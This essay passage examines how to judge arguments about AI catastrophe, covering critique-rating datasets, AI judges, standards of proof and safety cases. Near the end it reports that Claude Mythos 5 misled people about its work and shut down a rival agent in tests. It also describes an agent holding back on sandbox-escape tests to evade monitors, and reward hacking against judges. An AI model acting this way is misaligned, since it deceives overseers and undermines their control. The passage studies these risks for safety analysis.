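Agreement between estimates can also be weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI models agree much more closely than human experts do. The models' average estimate is 10.2 percent, and nine in ten models fall between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But developers train these models on much of the same writing, so their similar answers may reflect only one body of opinion.

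## Judging whether a criticism is good

Critics can share the same views too, so an argument that has survived many objections may have been tested against only one, repeated many times. To decide how much weight criticism deserves, a reader needs to know who the critics were and whether their objections were good.

### Forums, journals and invited reviews

Many of the disputes described earlier took place on LessWrong and similar forums. A commenter can criticize a single sentence without writing a paper, and the author can answer at once. This is how Gallow learned of the objection that evenly matched plans can still share a likely first step. But nobody has to reply to a post, and commenters mostly raise objections that occur to them while reading. Checking a proof takes hours of unpaid work, which helps explain why the error in Harms's formula for corrigibility went unnoticed for about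 17 months.

A journal editor usually asks two or three specialists to read a whole paper, and the author has to answer them. Referees are well placed to notice an undefined term, an invalid step or an objection that somebody published decades ago. But a philosopher may not know how companies train language models, and an engineer may not know the literature on rational choice. Journals are also slow, so evidence about AI systems can be out of date by publication. For example, Thorstad's 2026 paper on instrumental convergence reports a conversation with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Referees' reports usually stay private, so readers can't see which objections the author faced, but they can read published replies, such as Dung's reply on survival stories.

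An organization that commissions reviews can reach people who would not otherwise have commented. The views of Open Philanthropy's reviewers of Carlsmith's report ranged from near certainty of catastrophe to almost complete dismissal. But the organizer decides whom to invite and what to ask them. Reviewers who have to give a probability for each of six premises may spend little time on whether those premises are the right ones.

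### Who takes part

All three kinds of criticism depend on who is willing to take part. Suppose 200 experts read an argument and half of them find it convincing. If 30 percent of the convinced readers join the discussion and only 5 percent of the others do, it will have 30 supporters and 5 critics. A newcomer would see six supporters for every critic, although the readers were evenly split.

Having many critics is less useful than it seems when they share assumptions. Twenty careful readers who learned the subject from the same few essays may all overlook the same error. Shared assumptions also made the repeated failures to design a corrigible agent less informative.

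Many critics from outside AI safety have never encountered the argument. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, yet 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell roughly into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

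People who learn the arguments may find them convincing, or people who find the subject implausible may stop reading early. We can't tell which from a survey taken at one time. Some experts may also know the idea but not its name, since it isn't hard to see that a machine can't finish a task after someone switches it off. Still, if only about one expert in five has heard of the thesis, a poll of AI experts in general is weak evidence about whether it is true. That is no reason to dismiss sceptics who know the argument well, such as Thorstad and Gallow.

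### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

A critic's background does not settle whether a criticism is right, so somebody has to judge the criticism itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this numerically in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They focus on what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody can look up the answers, and there is no agreed method for finding them, but people can make progress by considering arguments.

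They assume that an argument is easier to judge than a conclusion, especially when the judge can see the text the argument responds to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the ethical theory that judges actions by the good they do, and Bob objects that it works poorly with infinite amounts of good. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the objection is sensible if Alice said nothing about infinity, and nearly irrelevant if she limited her claim to finite cases.

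Cooper and colleagues find this premise hard to justify in theory but offer some evidence for it. Philosophers have settled few major debates, yet people on both sides often agree about which arguments matter, and philosophy textbooks mainly teach arguments.

Even perfect judgements of individual arguments would not be enough to reach an overall conclusion. If five objections each weaken a position by a fifth, an assessor still has to work out whether they are distinct or restate the same point.

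### The seven ratings

Each entry in the dataset pairs a position with a critique that tries to refute it. The position may be a short argument or a whole essay. Raters give the critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
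| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

An example from the scoring instructions shows how centrality and strength differ. The position is that AI can remember everything, which makes AI agents *potentially* very dangerous. The critique describes an agent that remembers a lot and is not very dangerous. If this counterexample works, the critique has fairly high strength, because it refutes the claim that such memory *necessarily* makes an agent dangerous. But its centrality is very low, because the position doesn't include that claim. A critique of Bostrom's thesis about "many" agents would get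 similar scores if it described an agent that wants to switch itself off.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the degree to which the critique refutes the position as a whole. If the product is 0.25, a reader who found the position convincing should become a quarter less confident in it. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50 percent likely to be true, and that Z follows from either one. Z is then 75 percent likely. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers the probability of Z by a third, to 50 percent, so its centrality is about 1/3.

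To get the overall score, raters start with the same product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation may get only 0.5 if the text around it is confused and full of mistakes.

Some of the other rules resemble the principle of charity and the checks on counterexamples described earlier. When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest. They give no credit for appeals to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this view", or for points that anyone who held the position would already have considered. A critique is somewhat weaker if a small, obvious change would save the position. Proposed methods and experiments are an exception. A critique that finds a loophole in a method for aligning AI can still score highly when the loophole is easy to close, because someone had to find it before it could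 be closed.

### The case of Aunt Dahlia

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the ratings with an argument about the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The argument is supposed to be a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

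One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it would be just as true if she were wrong about Bertie. Similarly, someone who says that a child believes in Santa Claus is not claiming that Santa exists. Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld gave this critique 0 overall, and a third rater, Chi Nguyen, gave it 0.05. All three gave it full marks for clarity, and also for centrality, because the counterexample would fail if premise 1 were a moral claim.

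Another critique is that the "ought" is already in premise 2. The conclusion follows only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes" includes her moral beliefs. Premise 2 then implies that whenever she thinks people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. To check it, we can limit premise 2 to her beliefs about matters of fact, which makes the premise purely factual, but then the conclusion no longer follows.

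Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to cross the gap, so scoring them by their conclusions would give them the same mark.

### Scoring a judge that was fooled

The language model Claude Opus 4 fell for the first critique. It reasoned that premise 1 "smuggles in normative content" through what Aunt Dahlia believes, and gave the critique 0.9 overall. To measure such mistakes, Cooper and colleagues take the difference between the model's rating and a person's on each dimension, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Here is the calculation against Emery Cooper's ratings:

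| Rating | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weighted loss | | | | | 0.73 |

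The worst possible loss is 1. If the person rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the formula uses only the clarity and overall ratings, because the others mean little when a rater can't tell what the critic is arguing. The mistake was one of the model's largest, and the model's average loss over the whole dataset was 0.242. By the same calculation, Oesterheld's ratings of this critique differ from Cooper's by only 0.02 and from Nguyen's by 0.045.

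The formula multiplies centrality by strength because people often disagree about how much of a criticism's value comes from each. Suppose a critic shows that a voting system violates some criterion and wrongly insists that the criterion is very important. One rater may see a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on an unimportant one, but the product should be low either way.

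### How far the raters agreed

A loss of 0.73 is informative only if careful people tend to agree about such critiques. To test this, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner each rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two other people rated some of them. The group then spent seven or eight hours in meetings about the results. Raters were supposed to change a score only if given a reason, not just because others disagreed.

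| Ratings | Average loss compared with the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model at the time | 0.169 |

Some of this convergence is automatic, because each person's final ratings are part of the final average. Discussion can also lead a whole group into the same mistake. But Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult ratings from language models, but they seemed to add little, so much of her improvement may have come from rereading the critiques, although she had also made some of her first ratings under earlier versions of the instructions.

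Discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, as the premise about arguments and conclusions predicts.

Three disagreements remained large. One was over a critique of the view that poverty does not make people less free because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd that only the second should count as unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique's strength depends on whether a reader shares the intuition, which may depend on what they already think about freedom. The same problem can arise with objections to AI safety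 arguments, many of which also rely on imagined cases.

Cooper rated 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques, and Oesterheld rated the next largest number, 211. A model that matches the ratings is therefore mostly matching Cooper's judgement. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

The team also warns that a judge could score well just by recognizing a critique's style, because language models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. The raters did not see who had written each critique, but they could often guess. Many positions also had only one critique, or only bad ones, which made it hard to test whether a model could pick out the best.

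### Language models as judges

By August 2026 the dataset, by then named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with two other tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They did this work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, with help from Anthropic.

| Test | Weight | What it measures | Estimated ceiling |
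|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Agreement with expert ratings of critiques | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Logical consistency of a model's beliefs and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers to multiple-choice questions about decision theory | about 100 |

The ceiling for LMCA is about 85 rather than 100 because human ratings are noisy, and even an ideal judge would not match them exactly. The ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

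According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average. Opus 5's score is therefore not the percentage of critiques it judged correctly. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If experts rated three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, a model that rated them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have a perfect correlation. It would reliably identify the best critique but greatly exaggerate how much damage each one does.

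The consistency test puts related questions to separate copies of the same model. For example, a model would fail if one copy gave Carlsmith's third premise a probability of 40 percent and another gave his third and fourth premises together 50 percent, because two premises can't be more likely to both be true than one of them alone. Language models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of this kind, but only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved count towards the index.

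Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning on a topic, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is good. A model could put the chance of AI ever harming anyone at zero and still pass a consistency test, as long as all its other answers fit that estimate.

### What training a judge improved

Drucker and Mahowald's experiment with definitions had already suggested that language models are too generous to objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to correct this by training Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker judge than the leading models, on LMCA's ratings. The model learned to rate a critique from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The trained model beat the original on the test set in all five splits of the data, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus.

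Most of the gain came from rejecting bad critiques. One of the test sets included 100 critiques to which the expert had given 0.1 or less:

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Original model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. But these figures could exaggerate the problem, since Cooper and colleagues chose some of the model-written critiques because AI judges disagreed about them or overrated them.

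Training might only have taught the model to distrust the way language models write. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the gain remained. The gain was less consistent in Mandarin, where the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five divisions of the data. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early. When they trained the model for longer on one division, its error in Mandarin fell from 0.084 to 0.055, but the trained model had already beaten the original on that division. The researchers acknowledge that a judge could also rely on superficial features that survive rewording.

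The error measure takes two critiques of the same position and penalizes a model for ranking them in the wrong order, in proportion to the difference between their human ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 carries a penalty of 0.8, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 carries a penalty of only 0.02. A model can therefore improve its score a lot by learning to recognize junk, even if it remains poor at comparing two decent critiques, which is often what people following a serious dispute need help with.

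The researchers hope that developers will eventually use judges like this one to train models to argue better. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem, because exploiting the judge's weaknesses may be easier for a model than improving its own reasoning.

### Choosing between research proposals

A good judge of objections may still have poor judgement about what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

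People also found this hard. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was 68 percent among judgements that a researcher still felt strongly about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

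The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the right proposal 60 percent of the time, and none of the others was clearly better than chance. That score could be partly luck. If all 19 models had fixed preferences unrelated to those of the researchers, their scores on the 92 pairs would typically fall within about 5 points of 50 percent, and the best would probably reach about 60. But two other results suggest that Fable 5 had some real ability. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it did more reasoning, and it was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

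If the 60 and 69 percent come from the same conditions, Fable 5 was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs improved by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

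The lowest-scoring model was right about 41 percent of the time, which Baig and colleagues describe as no better than chance. With so few pairs, a score like that may just be bad luck, or it may mean that a model consistently selects for something the researchers did not value, as seems to have happened with Fable 5 on the 18 pairs. In that case, removing the bias could help more than adding general ability.

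The comparison with people is not quite fair to the models, because the researchers had about six minutes alone with each proposal and another four to discuss it with a colleague, while the models judged without discussion. At least one researcher also felt sure about each pair, so the cases were relatively clear. On these cases, the models did worse than researchers who had discussed their judgements, but the result does not show that they did worse than a researcher working alone.

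### Why both results can hold

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scored near chance on TASTE. The contrast remains after adjusting for the tests' different scales. On the index, guessing scores 0 and the ceiling is about 91, and Opus 5 covered about 81 percent of that range. On TASTE, guessing scores 50 and researchers score about 77, and even Fable 5 covered only 37 percent of that range.

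A judge can tell whether the critique of premise 1 succeeds from the argument, the critique and some logic. But the value of a research proposal depends on whether the experiment will work and whether anyone will be able to use the result, which neither the judge nor the proposal's author knows yet. This is the most important difference between the two tasks, and it makes choosing a proposal more like forecasting, or judging a conclusion, than checking an argument.

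LMCA also mixes excellent refutations with fluent nonsense, so a judge that recognizes nonsense is already doing well. The TASTE proposals all came from one model and one procedure, so they have fewer obvious differences. LMCA's raters followed detailed rules, and one rater supplied nearly all the ratings, which gives a model a fairly consistent standard to match. The TASTE labels came from ten researchers who hardly agreed with one another at first.

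Models do much better at research decisions when they can see results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave them eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them use the results of each experiment to design the next. Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 43 percent as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the margin of error was wide. A poor first choice does less harm there because the next experiment can correct it, whereas in TASTE a model has to choose between two proposals without seeing the results of either.

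A language model can therefore help a reader check whether an objection is relevant to a claim and whether it succeeds, provided the reader then checks the model's reasoning. A model can be confidently wrong, as Opus 4 was about Aunt Dahlia. A model's opinion about which safety research an argument justifies deserves much less weight.

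## How strong an argument has to be

Two people can agree about every objection to an argument and still disagree about whether the argument is good enough, because they use different standards. Suppose both think that the case for an AI catastrophe, after all the criticism, supports a risk of 1 percent. One thinks the argument fails because the catastrophe probably won't happen. The other thinks it succeeds because governments should act on a 1 percent risk. People use at least four standards for arguments that nobody can fully formalize.

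### Four standards

Proof is the strictest standard and requires deriving the conclusion from premises that everyone accepts. Almost no claim about future machines can meet it, including the claim that they will be harmless, so demanding proof from only one side settles the dispute in advance. Proof can also be too lax a standard, as when a reader mistakes a theorem about optimal policies for a result about trained systems.

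Another standard is to accept a claim as long as people have searched hard for a counterexample and found none. Researchers who want a training method that works in the worst case have good reason to use it. It is too strict for forecasts, because a good forecast can fail in plausible ways. It is also too lax when few people have searched. Harms's formula for corrigibility, for example, would have passed for about 17 months before someone found a counterexample.

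A person can instead accept any claim whose probability is at least some threshold, such as 90 percent. This allows for uncertainty, but acceptable premises may not yield an acceptable conclusion. If an argument needs six independent premises and each meets the threshold with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that all six are true is only about 53 percent (0.9^6). A high threshold is also the wrong test for small risks. People sensibly buy fire insurance even though their house is unlikely to burn down this year.

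The remaining standard requires an answer to every known defeater. It is too strict if a critic can block any conclusion with a far-fetched objection, and too lax because people can meet it by never looking for defeaters. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a possibility that most AI companies' risk reports handle poorly, although the one on Anthropic's Claude Mythos handles it reasonably well. An AI might finish its training with largely benign motives and develop dangerous ones while people are using it. Until somebody pointed this out, a company could have answered every known objection without mentioning it.

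### The argument from inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the strength of evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. We want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

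Heather Douglas, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases is a study of the chemical dioxin, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumors. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumors will raise more false alarms, and one who doesn't will miss more real hazards. People who evaluate AI make similar choices. In a review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was about whether a model could automate research, so this mistake made the model look safer.

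Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. A batch of vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children, so the scientist who tests it can't know how much harm an error would do. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 1 percent has accepted that the evidence supports 1 percent and not 3 percent, and that judgement could be wrong too. Isaac Levi argued that people who are only trying to find the truth can set their own level of caution without considering practical consequences. That may be right for pure research, but it is hard to apply to a report meant to help a company decide whether to release a product.

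In 2013 Gregor Betz suggested that scientists should hedge their claims until no reasonable doubt remains, for instance by giving a range. This works well when every figure in the range leads to the same decision. Carlsmith's estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI ran from about 0.1 to 40 percent. That range is narrow enough to justify a precaution that takes very little money or effort, but far too wide to settle whether to adopt one that takes a lot.

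Rudner's argument is about how much evidence to ask for, and Douglas added that values are not themselves evidence. Human extinction would be terrible, which is a reason to prepare for it even if it is improbable, but not evidence that it will happen.

### A loss of 1,000 and a precaution costing 5

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 and a precaution costing 5 would prevent it. If the disaster has a probability of 1 percent, the expected loss is 10, so the precaution is worth buying. At 0.1 percent the expected loss is only 1, so the precaution isn't worth buying. The break-even point is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5 percent. (If the precaution only halved the risk, the break-even point would be 1 percent.) The precaution can therefore be worth buying even if the buyer is almost certain that the disaster won't happen.

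Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes a lecture in which Paul Christiano declined to give a probability of catastrophe, saying the danger was credible enough to prepare for whether the probability was 5, 50 or 90 percent. This is clearly right for a precaution that costs 5, because its break-even point is 0.5 percent, far below all three figures. But a precaution that costs 200 has a break-even point of 20 percent, so it is worth taking at 50 or 90 percent but not at 5. Henry concedes that how much we spend should depend on the odds.

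Some of Christiano's own proposals would require large sacrifices. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. If he is right, slowing down would be worth very large sacrifices. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent needs to know much more about the downsides of delay.

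### When the probability is fragile

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of many fires, but the 1 percent in the example might come from multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Suppose the person who made the estimate gave one premise 40 percent but could just as reasonably have given it 4 percent. Using 4 percent would lower the total to 0.1 percent, and the precaution would no longer be worth buying, so the decision would depend on which of two equally reasonable figures the person chose.

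If the two totals are equally credible, we could average them. The average risk is then 0.55 percent, the expected loss is 5.5, and the precaution is just worth its price. But averaging works badly when the possible loss is enormous. With a possible loss of 1,000,000, an argument that gives the disaster a chance of only 1 in 100,000 would justify spending up to 10. It is easy to invent many arguments that plausible, and some of them would call for opposite precautions. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger talks someone out of their money by promising an astronomically large reward.

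It may be better to find out more first. Suppose a study costing 1 would reveal whether the risk is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Half the time we would then buy the precaution for 5, and half the time we would accept an expected loss of 1. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 we would spend by buying the precaution at once.

Waiting for the study makes sense only if little of the risk falls before it is finished. If a third does, the plan's expected loss rises to about 5.7, and acting immediately is better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) makes this point about AI: if the people who expect huge risks soon are right, there isn't much time to wait for definitive evidence. However, the claim that time is short needs its own support, and the evidence is mixed. METR concluded that development at Anthropic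 was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own models and found only a small increase.

### Research, policy and deployment

An argument that is good enough for one purpose can be much too weak for another. A plausible story about how an AI might deceive its developers is enough to start a research project, because a mistaken project wastes only some money and a few people's time, and the researchers can stop whenever they like. Most arguments in this field easily meet that standard.

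Policies impose burdens on people who may not accept the argument for them. Those people can reasonably ask for reasons they can check, and for stronger ones if the policy is especially burdensome or hard to reverse. A rule requiring companies to report accidents needs less justification than a ban on training larger models.

A company that wants permission to deploy a system needs to support the claim that the system is safe enough. An argument for danger can defeat that claim even if it is too weak to show that a catastrophe is likely. For example, Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence would not justify a company's claim that its agents will never seek power.

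How strong an argument has to be also depends on who decides. Suppose releasing a system brings benefits worth 50 but risks the same loss of 1,000. Society gains on average if the risk is below 5 percent. A company that collects the full 50 but would bear only 100 of the loss gains on average at any risk below 50 percent. Even if the company judges the evidence honestly, it has reason to release systems that are far too dangerous for everyone else.

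### Who has to make the case

Thorstad thinks that people who warn of catastrophe have not yet made a strong enough case. He calls catastrophic goal pursuit a strong claim that needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and applies the same rule to policy. His examples of policy interest include the international summit that Britain held in 2023, a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. He describes this level of concern as unprecedented and wants equally strong arguments for it. He also points out that weak arguments could divert effort from poverty, global health or climate change.

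Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar view. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers criticizing environmentalists' predictions of doom, want people to examine the pathways to an AI catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind any estimate of its probability. They expect most of the new risks to resemble old ones and to need less sweeping remedies than alarmed people suppose. But they accept that AI brings real risks that developers and governments must account for.

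Others think the burden of proof should fall on developers. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under that rule, developers would have to persuade scientists that superintelligence would not be catastrophic, even if critics had not shown that it would be.

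MIRI's researchers don't rely on such a rule. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, and that this should motivate a rapid policy response. Because they claim that catastrophe is likely, Thorstad's demand for a strong argument fully applies to them.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on AI developers is that they choose to create the risk, get much of the gain and hold most of the evidence. The law already puts this burden on drug companies, which have to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

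The best reply is that regulators know how to test a drug. If nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI is safe, requiring developers to show it amounts to a ban, and the people who would have benefited from the AI didn't agree to that either. Ajeya Cotra of METR supports part of this reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which reports that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She takes this as a reason to produce much more evidence and develop shared standards, and she thinks companies should slow down when they need to.

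The two sides are partly talking about different claims. The claim that AI will probably destroy humanity needs a strong argument, but the claim that the risk is high enough to justify a given precaution needs only a well-supported probability above the break-even point, which may be low. The claim that a system is safe enough to release is also strong, so Thorstad's rule applies to the companies too.

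People still disagree about what should happen when nobody can make a strong case either way. Rudner's argument suggests that the default should depend on which mistake would be worse. This favors caution about systems that might cause irreversible harm, but only if the harm is more than a bare possibility. Otherwise the same reasoning would forbid nearly every new technology.

### How safety cases handle informal reasoning

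A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in Britain have long written them for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft. The structure resembles Toulmin's. A safety case starts with a main claim about a particular system and use, divides it into narrower claims, and supports each of those with evidence.

Suppose a company wants to show that a coding agent will not cause a catastrophe if its own staff use it for the next six months. It might argue that the agent lacks the skill to escape from its sandbox, and that monitors would catch it if it tried. To support the first claim, the company cites tests in which the agent tried to escape and failed. A reviewer objects that the agent may have recognized the tests and held back. In a good safety case, the company records this objection, known as a defeater, beside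 the claim it challenges. The company then either answers the objection, for example by training a copy of the agent specifically to escape, or lists it as a remaining doubt. The reasoning is still informal, but a reader can see which claim each objection challenges and whether anybody has dealt with it.

The main criticism is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved in its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft that had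 flown successfully for some thirty years was safe anyway.

The usual remedy is independent challenge, in which someone who did not write the case, and who gains nothing if it succeeds, tries to find flaws in it. Cotra wants to go further because she thinks that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify, and that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and find ways to test them than check a company's case line by line. This should reduce confirmation bias, because the company no longer chooses the questions.

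### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published something close to a safety case several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with an internal review and one by METR.

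By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The new rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. In tests designed to bring out bad behavior, Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work. When several agents had to compete in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival.

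The argument for "low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. In plainer words:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
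5. Mitigations such as monitoring will probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Mitigations are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic also lists limitations, which serve as recorded defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. For example, the models may hide stronger abilities or recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. The report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is not an independent judge of its own safety.

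Claim 3 is more confident than any of the four claims that support it. Those claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way Anthropic trained the new models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic says that two of them make severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose each is three times as likely to turn out well for a safe model as for a severely misaligned one. Four independent pieces are then 81 times (3^4) as likely to all turn out well for the safe model. But if all four depend on severe misalignment showing up in behavior Anthropic can observe, they could all be misleading for the same reason, and the true ratio might be little better than 3 to 1.

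Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

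An example shows how capability could matter so much. Suppose "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 2 percent, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means 60 percent. The chance that the misalignment exists and the mitigations would fail to contain it is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. With a loss of 1,000, that would justify a precaution costing 5. If there is only a 10 percent chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe at all, the risk falls to 0.08 percent, and the precaution is no longer worth buying. (The percentages are mine to illustrate the arithmetic, not Anthropic's or METR's.)

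Jurkovic and colleagues could not check much of the evidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the evidence, as Anthropic described it, supported the claims, but not whether the description was complete. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples that it left out of the public version and that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

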